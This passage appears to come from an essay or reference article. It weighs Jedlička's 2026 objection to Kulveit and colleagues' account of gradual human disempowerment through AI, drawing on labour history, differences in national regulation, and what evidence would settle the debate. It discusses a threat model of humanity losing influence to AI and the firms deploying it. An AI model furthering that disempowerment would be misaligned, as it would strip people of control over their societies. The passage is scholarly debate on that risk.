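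Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account makes people too passive. He argues that the account includes feedback that reinforces the decline but leaves out feedback that would slow it. Workers who expect to lose their jobs can organise, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers when they demanded rules on the use of AI in 2023. He also doubts that the same process would unfold everywhere, because societies differ. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States and protects workers more strongly, while China's government keeps tight control of the technology.

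The objection is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, and argue that companies' growing power would weaken that resistance. The history doesn't clearly support Jedlička either, since he concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. His point about differences between countries is stronger, because a permanent worldwide loss of influence would require every major political system to fail. But competition between countries could push them all towards the same choices. In the alternative Jedlička expects, the prospect of advanced AI may itself provoke serious conflict, possibly before the technology arrives.

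Kulveit and colleagues' argument would look much stronger if labour's share of income fell steadily from 60 per cent while the economy grew, and workers' protests failed to change policy. Lasting agreements like the one the Hollywood writers won would support Jedlička's argument, especially in industries where AI could already do the work more cheaply.
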